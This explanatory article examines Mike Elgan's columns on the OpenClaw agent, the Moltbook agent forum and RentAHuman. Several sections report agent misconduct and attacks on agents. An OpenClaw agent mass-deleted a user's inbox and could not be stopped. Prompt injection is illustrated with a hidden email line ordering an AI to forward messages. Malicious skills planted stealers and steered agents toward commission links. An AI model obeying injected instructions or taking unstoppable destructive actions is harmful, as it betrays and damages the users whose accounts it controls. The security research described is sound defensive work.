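# Mike Elgan's columns on AI agents in business and daily life

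## Mike Elgan and the subject of AI agents

Mike Elgan is an American technology journalist who writes an opinion column for Computerworld, a publication for people who manage business technology, and a newsletter called *Machine Society*. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence, and a small part of it concerns AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks for a person rather than only answering questions. His main text on agents is *OpenClaw*, a column of February 6, 2026, about a free personal agent of that name and the websites that appeared around it within days.

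Elgan was an editor before he became a columnist. According to TWiT's *Mike Elgan*, a profile on the site of a technology podcast network, he was chief editor of Windows Magazine and several other titles between the late 1990s and 2003. In *Mike Elgan*, an author biography on an IBM site, Elgan dates the start of that work to the early 1990s and adds that he spent two years as TWiT's news director, when he anchored its daily news show. On *About*, the biography page of his website, he calls himself a futurist as well as a journalist and columnist, so readers can expect forecasts along with reporting.

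The newsletter is the more personal outlet. Reletter's directory entry, *Machine Society*, lists 394 issues over six years and the motto "Cyberpunk non-fiction". Elgan brings the same taste to his Computerworld work, where he writes that the world growing up around OpenClaw "reads like every dystopian cautionary cyberpunk novel ever written". He also hosts a podcast with the journalist Emily Forlini, and their episode notes, in *Superintelligent*, are a useful month-by-month record of his thinking in 2026. His blog covers a wider range of subjects. In *The one fatal flaw in Google's 'Lake America' defense*, Elgan (2026) attacks Google for renaming Lake Ontario on its maps, and other posts that year discuss RSS readers and the benefits of walking.

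Foundry, the company behind Computerworld, says that more than 40,000 IT executives in over 30 countries rely on its events, and its page *Mike Elgan* presents him to them as a contributing columnist. Such readers may have to decide whether employees can install something like OpenClaw on a work laptop. Elgan's Computerworld columns offer them opinion. The phrase "security nightmare" in the February column comes from his colleague Steven Vaughan-Nichols, the count of malicious add-ons comes from researchers at the security firm Koi, and the share of fake accounts on one of the sites comes from a source that Elgan calls only "one report". Elgan does not describe installing or testing the agent. His own contribution is to choose the facts, interpret them and judge the people involved. His interpretation and judgments can be right or wrong regardless of whether the borrowed numbers are accurate.

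### One request, step by step

One of the jobs Elgan lists for OpenClaw is checking in for a flight, which shows fairly well how an agent differs from a chatbot.

Both depend on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to text. GPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known families. If a traveler types "check me in for my flight" to a chatbot with no connection to anything else, the model can produce decent instructions. It can tell the traveler to find the booking reference, go to the airline's site and enter a surname, but the traveler has to carry out those steps.

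Now suppose the traveler sends the same sentence over WhatsApp to OpenClaw, which runs on the traveler's own computer. The program first converts the message from WhatsApp's format into its own and identifies whose conversation it belongs to. It then passes the sentence to the language model, along with a list of available tools, such as a mailbox search and a web browser. The model still produces only text, but the text can now be a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for an airline confirmation. OpenClaw runs the search and gives the email to the model. The model's next output is a request to open the airline's check-in page and enter the booking reference and surname. OpenClaw does this and returns what the page shows. If the airline requires a passport number, the next request may be to read a file on the computer or to ask the traveler. The loop runs until the model's output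 is an ordinary sentence ("You're checked in, seat 14C"), which OpenClaw sends to the traveler over WhatsApp.

So an agent consists of a model that picks the next step, tools that carry it out, and permissions that let the tools work. A common definition is older than the current models. Communications of the ACM's *AI Agents* traces the idea to software engineering of the early 2000s and describes agents by their ability to plan and act autonomously towards a goal. Language models let people state that goal in a casual sentence. Agentic AI is the general name for AI built to work this way. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, describes it much like the flight example, as language models that plan actions, call outside tools and carry out tasks with little human oversight.

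A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes how its writer set up a new assistant, naming it Cy, giving it a "sharp and efficient" manner, choosing Claude as its "brain" and connecting it to WhatsApp and Telegram. Claude is also available as a chatbot in a browser, and Cy differed from that chatbot in what it could access. Companies now give their chatbots tools too, which makes the two kinds of product harder to distinguish, so a system's access is a safer guide than its maker's label.

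A skill is a text file of instructions that gives an OpenClaw agent a new ability, and people can write and share them. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI that writes the code. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, attributes much of the popularity of assistants like OpenClaw to how easy they make vibe coding. OpenClaw's creator, the software engineer Peter Steinberger, vibe-coded the first version as a weekend project in November 2025. Elgan reports that its original purpose was to let Steinberger vibe-code on a PC by texting it from a phone.

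### Why access cuts both ways

Without access to the mailbox, the agent in the flight example would have to ask the traveler for the booking reference, and without a browser it would only be a chatbot. BBC Science Focus' *Calls, bills and life admin taken care of* points out that writing prompts for a chatbot can become a job of its own and still leave the user with emails, appointments and bills to deal with. OpenClaw is meant to handle these tasks, but the user must first give it access to files, social media and email accounts.

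A mailbox permission rarely covers only airline emails. The search that finds a boarding time can also find a password-reset link from a bank. An ordinary app's programmer decides in advance which data the app uses and when, whereas an agent decides this as it runs. Fortune (2026) attributes much of OpenClaw's risk to the software deciding on its own when to use its skills and how to chain them, which can turn a small mistake in permissions into a serious problem. One person interviewed by Fortune imagined an agent booking a restaurant table while it had access to a calendar full of personal information. Even without malice, harm could result if the agent landed on the wrong page or put the wrong detail in a form.

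Attackers can make the problem worse, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. This works because the traveler's request and the contents of the email both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish its owner's instructions from those in a document. For example, a fake confirmation email could contain a line in white letters on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to forward the last fifty messages to a certain address. A chatbot without tools might at worst repeat the line, but an agent with access to the mailbox can forward the messages.

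By default, the part of OpenClaw that receives messages accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. This keeps strangers from talking to it directly, but it doesn't protect against a malicious email that the agent fetches itself. An attack can also spread from one program to another. Krebs on Security quotes an analysis of an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, which compares the case to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into using one person's authority on behalf of another. The developer had authorized Cline, but once compromised, Cline passed that authority to a second agent that the developer had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to".

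The ADM+S Centre places OpenClaw somewhere between modest automation and the visions of automated workers, because permissions, available tools and human-made limits still constrain it. That seems right, and it means that what the agent can do depends heavily on how each person sets it up. *OpenClaw* describes the most permissive setup, in which the agent can reach everything stored on a computer and connect to over a hundred other programs. A cautious user could instead give it a spare computer and a new email account, which would be much safer but would leave it without information about the flight.

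### Use it, disclose it, don't be captured

Elgan is alarmed about agents, but he uses AI a good deal. In December 2025 he had Google's Gemini read the first book of Marcus Aurelius' *Meditations* and list the virtues in it, and he posted the result on his blog. In the notes to a podcast episode of May 26, 2026, Elgan and Forlini published his "Super Prompt", a long instruction to paste before a question, which he had adapted from one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Most of it is meant to prevent flattery, with instructions to lead with the strongest counterargument, attach confidence levels, and hold a position unless the user brings new evidence or a better argument. Its instruction never to make anything up is less useful, because a model produces a false date by the same process as a true one.

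Elgan thinks other people should always disclose how they use AI. He announced his Computerworld column on the subject, *Always disclose how you use AI*, on January 24, 2026, in a blog post that ended with a note that he had made the post's words and image without AI. The column starts with professions that already have disclosure norms, such as medical journal editing, and extends the idea to anyone who sends emails or builds slide presentations at work. His reasoning is based on trust, since readers increasingly assume that AI helped produce whatever they receive and have to guess how much if the writer doesn't tell them.

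The OpenClaw column, published thirteen days later, ends with a disclosure of this kind. Elgan writes that he fact-checked the piece with Gemini 3 Pro, through an assistant from the search company Kagi, and with Kagi's and Google's search engines. After writing it, he used the grammar tools in Lex, a word processor with AI features, to find typos and suggest word changes. He also discloses that his son works at Kagi. The son, Kevin Elgan, is Kagi's head of education and produces the podcast, whose episode notes regularly repeat the disclosure. Readers can discount any praise of Kagi accordingly, though the OpenClaw column contains none.

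This disclosure is relatively specific because Elgan names the products and says at what stage he used them. He does not say which claims he checked or whether the tools caught anything. Two errors remain in the column, where he writes "Moltbot", an earlier name of the agent, but plainly means Moltbook, the discussion site for agents.

The division of labor fits Elgan's view of writing. In a March 17, 2026 post, he wrote that good prose expresses an individual life and that AI "will never be able to do it". The podcast notes are a partial exception, which Elgan also discloses. A chatbot writes the first draft of the summary, and the hosts say they edit it heavily.

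The third part of Elgan's attitude is a worry about people more than software. In "We live in the age of capture", a post from April 3, 2026, he recalls a private mailing list for jokes and profane limericks that he ran with three former co-workers. About twelve years before the post, one of them suddenly turned into a troll who argued with everything and stated falsehoods as facts, and the others eventually threw him out. Elgan says he has since watched many people change in a similar way, falling into conspiracy theories or all-consuming political or religious devotion, and has lately seen it happen with AI chatbots and "AI slop", the mass of cheap machine-made content online. He tells his friends that "AI isn't the answer to everything" and asks them to hold on to their individuality and sanity.

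The evidence for this is thin. The one case he describes in detail happened years before ChatGPT, and although he expects the number of captured people to keep growing, he calls this an idea he has. His claim also concerns devotion, while people mostly want agents for dull tasks such as flight check-in, which they can hand over without believing much about AI. The two subjects are more closely related in a solo episode of May 20, 2026, in which Elgan discussed heavy users who cannot stop, including programmers who vibe-code for sixteen hours at a time, and offered ways to cut down.

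Elgan is not always gloomy about AI. In the OpenClaw column, he wrote that "horrible things are going to emerge from all this". Two and a half weeks later, he and Forlini recorded an episode about how relentlessly negative talk about technology is. The episode's summary includes the view that most AI problems are probably temporary.

### Which of the texts are about agents

Only the OpenClaw column is entirely about agents. The disclosure column and the posts on capture and on writing concern AI in general, mostly chatbots and the content they produce. A March 11, 2026, post on AI and jobs, in which Elgan expects companies to need more workers, also concerns AI in general and never mentions agents. A column he announced on December 5, 2025, covers a related subject, digital twins, here meaning AI simulations of particular people or groups that speak or answer for them. Digital twins represent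 a person's views rather than run errands as agents do, but both act in a person's name, so they raise some of the same questions about consent.

On the podcast, agents come up mainly in discussions of vibe coding. By the fall of 2026, the newsletter had moved on to other subjects, with headlines about banning superintelligence, whether AI is conscious, data centers, and competition with China. Elgan therefore makes his direct case about agents mostly in one column, published nine days after Moltbook went online.

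## OpenClaw and Moltbook: what the agents were doing

OpenClaw, the agent in the flight example, runs on Mac, Windows and Linux computers, and users send it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or Signal. It can use a language model on the same computer, but it usually uses one from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The program is free, but users need their own paid accounts for most of the companies' models. Elgan's column, *OpenClaw*, covers all of this but omits the program's timer, which matters a great deal for Moltbook.

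*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw into the skills, a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, and a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist in a text file. Other text files make one agent different from the next. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of Moltbook's first twelve days, describes a file for the agent's character, one for how it appears to others, and one for a condensed history that the agent often writes itself. OpenClaw feeds these files to the model when the agent wakes. An agent can therefore act while its owner sleeps, following instructions that the owner wrote weeks earlier or never read.

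Elgan's timeline begins in November 2025, when Steinberger started the project, then called Clawdbot. On January 20, 2026, the technology writer Federico Viticci published a long piece about it that went viral. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27, after a trademark request from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He released a new version on January 29 and changed the name to OpenClaw on January 30. Two related sites had opened on January 28: ClawHub, the public directory of skills, and Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Moltbook's founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, said publicly that AI had written all of the site's code.

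### Elgan against the "hive mind"

The agents dazzled the press. Elgan quotes a Tech Buzz headline, "Singularity Reached?", and a Forbes claim that 1.4 million agents had formed a "hive mind". Others described an autonomous society with its own government, economy and lobster-themed religion, called Crustafarianism.

Elgan replied that most agents posted because their owners had heard about the site, signed up and told them to. "The subject matter, opinions, ideas and claims are coming from people, not AI," he wrote. In his account, an owner either supplies a topic or dictates the post word for word. When an agent comments, the software uses someone else's post as a prompt and publishes the model's reply, much as a person might paste a Reddit post into ChatGPT and post the answer as a comment. He added that most of the viral posts about Moltbook were staged or faked, and named Mockly, a tool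 for making fake screenshots of the site.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. An owner can order a post without choosing its subject, and a model can produce a mechanical reply that nobody asked for.

Elgan was certainly right that people could do what he described. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes researchers who point out that any owner can command an agent to publish exact wording. *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security firm Wiz's account of its own investigation, reports that a person could even post as an "agent" without having one, because the site had no way to check. There is also some evidence for Elgan's claim about the screenshots, but not enough to support his "most". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most viral ones to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not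 exist.

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 1.5 million accounts is Moltbook's own count of sign-ups, which *Let There Be Claws* (2026) dates to February 2. The count reached 1.6 million by February 5, according to Fortune (2026), and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the homepage later advertised more than 2.8 million. These counts were unreliable because Moltbook did not limit registrations, so a simple script could create millions of accounts. The Daily Wire reported that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had registered about 500,000 himself, or about a third of the 1.5 million.

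The figure of 17,000 human owners comes from Wiz, which counted them in Moltbook's database. That works out to an average of 88 of the 1.5 million accounts per owner, but most owners may have had far fewer. Excluding Nagli's half million accounts lowers the average to about 59. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) later listed 845 active agents with identifiable owners, each linked to a different account on X (formerly Twitter). This fits a site where a few people registered enormous numbers of agents and most had one or two, but it is only a hint, because the list was limited to agents with relatively distinctive output and one person can hold several X accounts.

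Elgan attributes the claim that 99% of the accounts were fake to "one report", which he does not name. The figure most likely comes from the same division, since 17,000 is 1.1% of 1.5 million, which leaves 98.9% of accounts without a separate person behind them. If that is what "fake" meant, the label is odd, because the site's accounts are supposed to belong to software.

A different count gives almost the same percentage. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) finds that only 20,894 agents, or 1.4% of the advertised total, had posted anything by February 2, and explains that many owners never configured or activated theirs. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) includes agents that only commented and reaches about 185,000, or 12%. Most accounts were empty by either count, which is a fair objection to Forbes's figure of 1.4 million minds. It doesn't support Elgan's claim about proxies,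 because an empty account has no posts that a person could have dictated.

### Who directed the posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), published six days after the column, is the study that comes closest to a direct test. Li analyzed the timing of 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of four, four and four hours give a value of zero, while gaps of one, one and ten hours, which have the same average, give a value above 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced.

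The method classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. The autonomous share rose from 9.2% between January 30 and February 2, at the height of the excitement, to 39.3% between February 7 and 10. If the method works, Elgan's description fits the days that produced the headlines better than the days after his column.

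Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had made news. None of the six started with a clearly regular account. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular posters. Li also attributes the anti-human manifestos to people, mainly because they fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of posts after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. The origin of the "secret language" posts remained unclear.

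This is good support for Elgan, but the percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Li could not classify the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times, so the human-influenced group amounts to about a tenth of all the agents that posted. Li also had no posts of known origin to check the method against. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents up to the end of March, acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell which ones are autonomous. Li relies on the shutdown for validation, but Li's paper says in one passage that the human-run agents return first and in another that the heartbeat-driven agents resume before the humans re-engage.

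Irregular timing can also have causes other than human prompting. Lewis mentions laptops that shut down, owners who run out of paid model usage, and agents that wake because another agent has mentioned them. An agent that posts every hour for half the day, on a laptop that is off for the other half, has a coefficient of variation of about 1.7. That is well inside Li's human-influenced range, even if nobody has prompted the agent.

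Li dates the consciousness theme to a January 28 post about error correction in several fields, and considers the post too sophisticated to be an agent's unaided work. It appears to be by an agent called Dominus, whose comments Lewis timed. One 601-character comment came 0.43 seconds after the previous one, too fast for a person to have typed it. A person may still have told Dominus what to write about, which the timing would not show.

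Moltbook's instruction files are better evidence about the ordinary post. An owner installs Moltbook as a skill, which includes an instruction for the agent to add the site to its heartbeat. The agent then regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it: look at the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps write a post. Li describes the same arrangement in the first two weeks, with checks at least four hours apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 1.3 million posts with archived copies of the files and found six changes to the instructions in 40 days. Agents ignored general advice, such as to stay on topic, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist at the start of March halved daily posts.

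That is hard to reconcile with Elgan's picture of people "typing prompts directing software to post about specific topics". If owners had been typing every post, a changed file on someone else's server is unlikely to have halved their output. A good part of the activity after installation seems to have come from a standing instruction that Moltbook had largely written.

AI agents can post unattended. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put their own agents on Moltbook. A timer started a session for each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions in a week, and the agent followed a seven-step routine. The researchers wrote the routine and sometimes had to restart a session by hand, but they did not prompt each post.

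Lai and colleagues, who interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, give a clearer picture of what owners contribute. About 94% of those surveyed had changed their agent's setup, 53% had supplied material of their own, and 45% had given the agent a persona. One owner talked with his agent about books and much else and said he "gave my agent a library card". Another "didn't really care too much" what his agent wrote, as long as it collected points and nobody flagged it as spam. The owners describe steering their agents more than dictating to them, but they were volunteers describing their own conduct, the interviewees were all men, and Moltbook keeps no record of whether an owner drafted a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls the typical agent "a programmable persona", whose beliefs and topics come from files that a person wrote, and adds that owners probably differ in how much freedom they give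 their agents.

The posts look machine-written. Lai and colleagues measured how much a single author's posts differed in meaning over a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Reddit users averaged 0.79 and Moltbook agents 0.49. If owners had mostly been dictating posts word for word, the agents should have scored closer to Reddit users. The gap counts less against the milder version of Elgan's claim, in which people supply the topic and a model writes the posts.

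Elgan's account of the comments holds up better. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of posters never returned to their own threads and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Nearly two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting there is social or "an as-if performance", and these numbers favor the second view. Elgan overstates the case when he says that a comment is "exactly" like a Reddit post pasted into ChatGPT, because the model also receives the agent's character and memory files, and the case for novelty starts from that difference.

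### The case that something new happened

Some of the excitement came from people who know the technology well. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared Moltbook to the takeoff of machine intelligence in science fiction. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls OpenClaw a glimpse of a future in which agents act with little human input. Li, who picked apart the viral stories, still thinks something unprecedented was happening. A well-known Stanford experiment in 2023 put 25 AI characters in a closed simulation, whereas Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents reading and answering one another in public. However, while the excitement was still fresh, Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that both only feel new.

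Lewis gives the most detailed evidence that the agents produced something new. An agent called AI-Noon, which served a Muslim household in Singapore, brought up the *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to judging whether a skill from a stranger is safe to install. eudaemon_0 posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly a fifth of them less than a second after the one before, too quickly for a person to have typed them. Within the twelve days, other agents used the word in more than 4,600 posts and comments, over two-thirds of which mentioned neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0.

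Lewis infers from eudaemon_0's public posts that it wrote the idea into its own memory files, which Lewis did not have. The spread of the word is clear, though, and it fits neither Elgan's account nor the one he was attacking. The idea originally came from people, since it reached Moltbook through a family that had built its religious tradition into an assistant's configuration. It is much harder to believe that thousands of later uses came from owners who each decided to have their agents discuss hadith scholarship. The agents passed on material that people had given them and used it in a way the family had probably not planned, which is a real finding but far from evidence of a society.

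### Real harm from a staged show

After his debunking, Elgan adds, "But it's still dangerous." His main example is the exposure of 1.5 million agents' access keys, along with private messages. An access key is a string of characters that a program uses to prove to a site which account it is acting for, so anyone who has the key can act as that agent.

The figures come from Wiz, whose researchers found that a configuration mistake had left Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. Besides the keys, it held some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. A few of those conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, which owners or their agents had shared believing the messages were private. Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of January 31, and the last fix was in place a little over three hours later. Elgan's column, published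 on February 6, does not mention the repair. Wiz does not report that criminals got to the data first, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently discovered the same hole, so it was not hard to find.

Strangers could also alter posts, which Wiz considers worse than the leak. An altered post could do more harm on Moltbook than on an ordinary forum because it could carry a prompt injection, and its readers were programs, many with access to someone's files and email. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* similarly notes that the keys would have let an attacker plant malicious instructions under a trusted agent's name. Attackers could also attempt prompt injection without the open database. The Simula Research Laboratory, whose work Li cites, found injection attempts in 2.6% of the content it examined, and *When Agents Talk* describes people who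 got around the site's checks on agents to run spam and injection campaigns.

Elgan was right that a staged spectacle can do damage, but the danger he describes doesn't fit well with his account of who was posting. A person who tells an agent to publish one paragraph and watches it happen has a fair chance of noticing if it starts doing something else. The risk is greater for an owner who installed the skill and went to bed, leaving the agent to read strangers' posts every half hour. Elgan first argues that Moltbook is "really humans interacting via AI chatbots", but later in the column he comes closer to this second case, listing Moltbook among the dangers as a network where agents talk to each other, "passing off tasks, collaborating and learning".

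## Who is responsible when an agent does harm

In *OpenClaw*, Elgan describes Moltbook as one part of a chain that also includes the insecure agent itself, its open directory of skills, and a marketplace where agents can hire people. In principle, an instruction could pass from a stranger's skill to an agent, then to other agents on Moltbook, and from one of those to a person with a car. "And when horrible things do happen, who's to blame?" Elgan asks. As far as he can tell, nobody involved is willing to take responsibility.

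Three people launched the four parts. Steinberger made the agent and ClawHub, Schlicht made Moltbook, and the software engineer Alexander Liteplo opened the RentAHuman marketplace three days after ClawHub and Moltbook appeared. Elgan has no example of harm that passed through all four, so the chain is a forecast. He does have evidence about single links, and the best of it is about ClawHub.

### Malware in the skill directory

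Elgan's figure of 341 malicious skills comes from Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the directory. About one in eight was malicious, and 335 of these seem to belong to a single campaign. Koi published the audit in the voice of an OpenClaw agent named Alex, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

Someone who wants summaries of YouTube videos finds a skill with professional-looking documentation, which says that another program must be installed first. On a Mac, the instructions lead to a script that the user must paste into Terminal, the app for typing commands. The script downloads Atomic Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser data, documents and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

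Elgan writes that these 335 skills tried to infect Apple computers, but he omits that the same fake requirement sent Windows users to a program that records keystrokes. The program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot scan. An IT manager with an office full of Windows laptops could wrongly conclude from Elgan's version that they were not a target.

Koi counted published skills, not installations or victims, and used the post to introduce its own skill scanner. By February 16 it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen below 8%. Elgan's "full of malware" is a bit strong for either count, though a phone app store with a similar rate of malware would not survive.

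ClawHub then added some of the checks that Elgan had complained were missing. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the directory began screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a tool called ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, the team still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. The publisher of one had added 22 megabytes of filler to a text file, which made it too big for many scanners to process.

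Another of the five, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. It instructed the agent to fetch a product list from the publisher's site before answering any question about money. The agent was then to recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Virus scanners are poorly suited to catching this because the harmful part is an ordinary sentence telling the agent which link to use.

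OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, and on June 1 ClawHub announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA would help with screening. Palo Alto Networks lists a Koi product as its own, so its researchers can't independently confirm Koi's numbers. Still, ClawHub had at least some of the missing checks in place within months, which supports Elgan's view that such checks were feasible.

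### Who signed up and who got paid

According to Elgan, a hire on RentAHuman starts when an agent following a user's instructions reaches a task that requires a human body. The agent searches the site's database of people by location, skills and hourly rate, picks one and sends a booking command. The person does the task and receives stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to the US dollar. In the process RentAHuman advertised in December 2026, the requester also specifies in advance what proof of completion is needed, and the site holds the money in escrow until the requester reviews the proof and releases the payment. An agent can choose the worker, but a person can also do everything through a browser.

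By February 4, more than 40,400 people had registered and 46 agents had connected, or about 878 people for each agent. Elgan took this as "tens of thousands of people signing up to take orders from AI". But with so few agents connected, most of those people may have had no orders to take.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) retrieved the 303 job listings publicly visible on February 20, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. People had posted 204 of them through the ordinary web page, or at least through a browser, and 28 accounts had posted the other 99 through channels meant for software. In total, 168 listings were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 9 partly filled and 37 completed. But 35 of the 37 completed listings showed no position filled, so only two had any worker on record.

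One of the two researchers tried a job, following an Instagram page as the listing asked and sending a screenshot, but the requester never accepted his application and he wasn't paid. A reporter also earned nothing, judging by the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026).

Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* gives a much larger figure of more than 11,000 job ads. That figure probably counts positions rather than listings, since a single listing can ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. The 303 listings in February had 12,049 positions in total, exactly the number of "bounties" on the site's homepage that day.

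Some people did get paid. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was low and paid someone to deliver more. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a job in Porto that paid €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, and one in Budapest that paid $70 for two hours of holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to test the site, offered the money.

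Weiler is closer to the typical customer than the beer-buying agent. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from May 31, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 carried a "human" label and 72 an agent or bot label, and requesters had already cancelled 404. The labels are unverified, but Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. By December the site had 787,000 profiles. The public data don't show payments, and none of these sources gives the total that workers have earned, but the partial evidence suggests that most have earned nothing.

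### An invented case: the stolen camera

Suppose Dana tells an OpenClaw agent to find a good used camera for under $600 and get it to the office by Friday. The agent finds a private seller who wants $450 for a model that usually costs $900. It pays, learns that the seller won't ship, and hires Tom through RentAHuman for $30 to collect the parcel from an apartment building. The camera was stolen in a burglary, and the police are waiting when Tom picks it up.

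The errand is unremarkable. RentAHuman's homepage lists "Collect a package" among its suggested tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar found a real listing from an agent called Clawdia for someone to hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time.

The burglar is guilty whatever anyone else did. Dana knew the budget and the deadline but never saw the ad. If she had told the agent to ask before spending money, she would have seen the half-price offer and might have questioned it. The agent's developer didn't know about this camera but knew the software could spend money and hire people, and could have made asking first the default. The model company's servers processed the ad, the price and the refusal to ship, but no employee read any of it. The company's chance to prevent the purchase came earlier, when it could have trained the model to be suspicious of a bargain with no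 receipt.

RentAHuman had the pickup address, the fee and Dana's account, but not the ad. It could verify who is behind each account and ask for some evidence of ownership before a pickup. Mehta and Deshkumar showed that basic screening is possible. Their seven simple rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after labeling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings. The rules flag things like bulk account creation and payment outside the site, and none would have caught Tom's errand.

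Tom had an address and the promise of $30. He could have asked for a receipt, but the site had hundreds of thousands of other profiles, so he had a reason not to be difficult. In February he probably couldn't have told whether a person or a program was hiring him, because 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels.

So the person with the least information took the greatest risk, which is the sort of outcome Elgan fears. The easiest safeguard was one question to Dana before the payment. She could have requested it and the developer could have built it in, so they bear more of the responsibility than Tom or the marketplace.

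A court might find it harder. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian attorney, points out that criminal liability generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that civil liability depends on what a person should have foreseen. Dana intended nothing wrong. The software that handled all the warning signs has no legal identity, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. But civil law often makes innocent people bear losses. For example, someone who unknowingly buys stolen goods usually has to give them back.

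In a nastier example from the commentary, a stalker tells an agent to learn someone's daily routine, and the agent splits the job into errands for strangers. One worker notes when a person leaves a building, another photographs an address, and a third writes down which car is parked outside. No worker sees enough to be suspicious. The guilty person is obvious in principle but hard to find, so the useful remedy is a record of who controls each agent. Such a record would help little in Dana's case, where everyone except perhaps the burglar is easy to find and the dispute is over who pays for an honest failure.

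Tom's legal status could also matter, because employers are usually liable for what employees do on the job and less often for what independent contractors do. JURIST notes that courts disagree about gig workers. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage, while an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The commentary argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. That is one lawyer's opinion, and a single $30 errand would be a weak test of it.

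### What the builders can say for themselves

Elgan reports Steinberger's position that OpenClaw is a powerful hobby project, and that users have to configure it carefully to keep it secure and prevent unintended actions. Elgan concludes that Steinberger "is taking no responsibility for what happens", which goes further than that position. A person who gives away software and warns that it is dangerous has at least told users about the risks. Users also decide whether to put it on a work laptop, and Elgan calls tens of thousands of them careless for installing it.

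But careful configuration is difficult even for experts. Krebs on Security recounts how Meta's director of AI safety watched OpenClaw start mass-deleting her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb". O'Reilly, who had also found the hole in Moltbook's database, warned that some users were leaving OpenClaw's control page open to outsiders on the internet. Advice to configure agents carefully is therefore not much protection for a Computerworld reader's sales team.

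Steinberger's reply is even weaker for ClawHub, a public directory he released himself. Users can restrict what an agent may access, but they can't remove malware from the directory by changing settings on their laptops. The later screening, deletions and bans suggest that the project eventually accepted some responsibility for the directory.

A broader defense is that people learn what agents can do by releasing them. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* ranks OpenClaw with Linux and the first iPhone, and says its release marked the moment when autonomous agents left the research lab. Liteplo's company makes a similar case in *RentAHuman*, a profile on the site of Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs it. The company says projects such as an AI-managed laundromat teach it how agents hire, spend and recover from failures.

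Openness helped people find faults faster. Koi could check every skill because ClawHub was public, and Mehta and Deshkumar could download the RentAHuman listings without logging in. But some of the people who dealt with the consequences had never agreed to take part. Seven of the listings asked workers to phone a public library, whose staff had not installed anything, and report the answers to an automated system.

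### "Zero concept of ethics"

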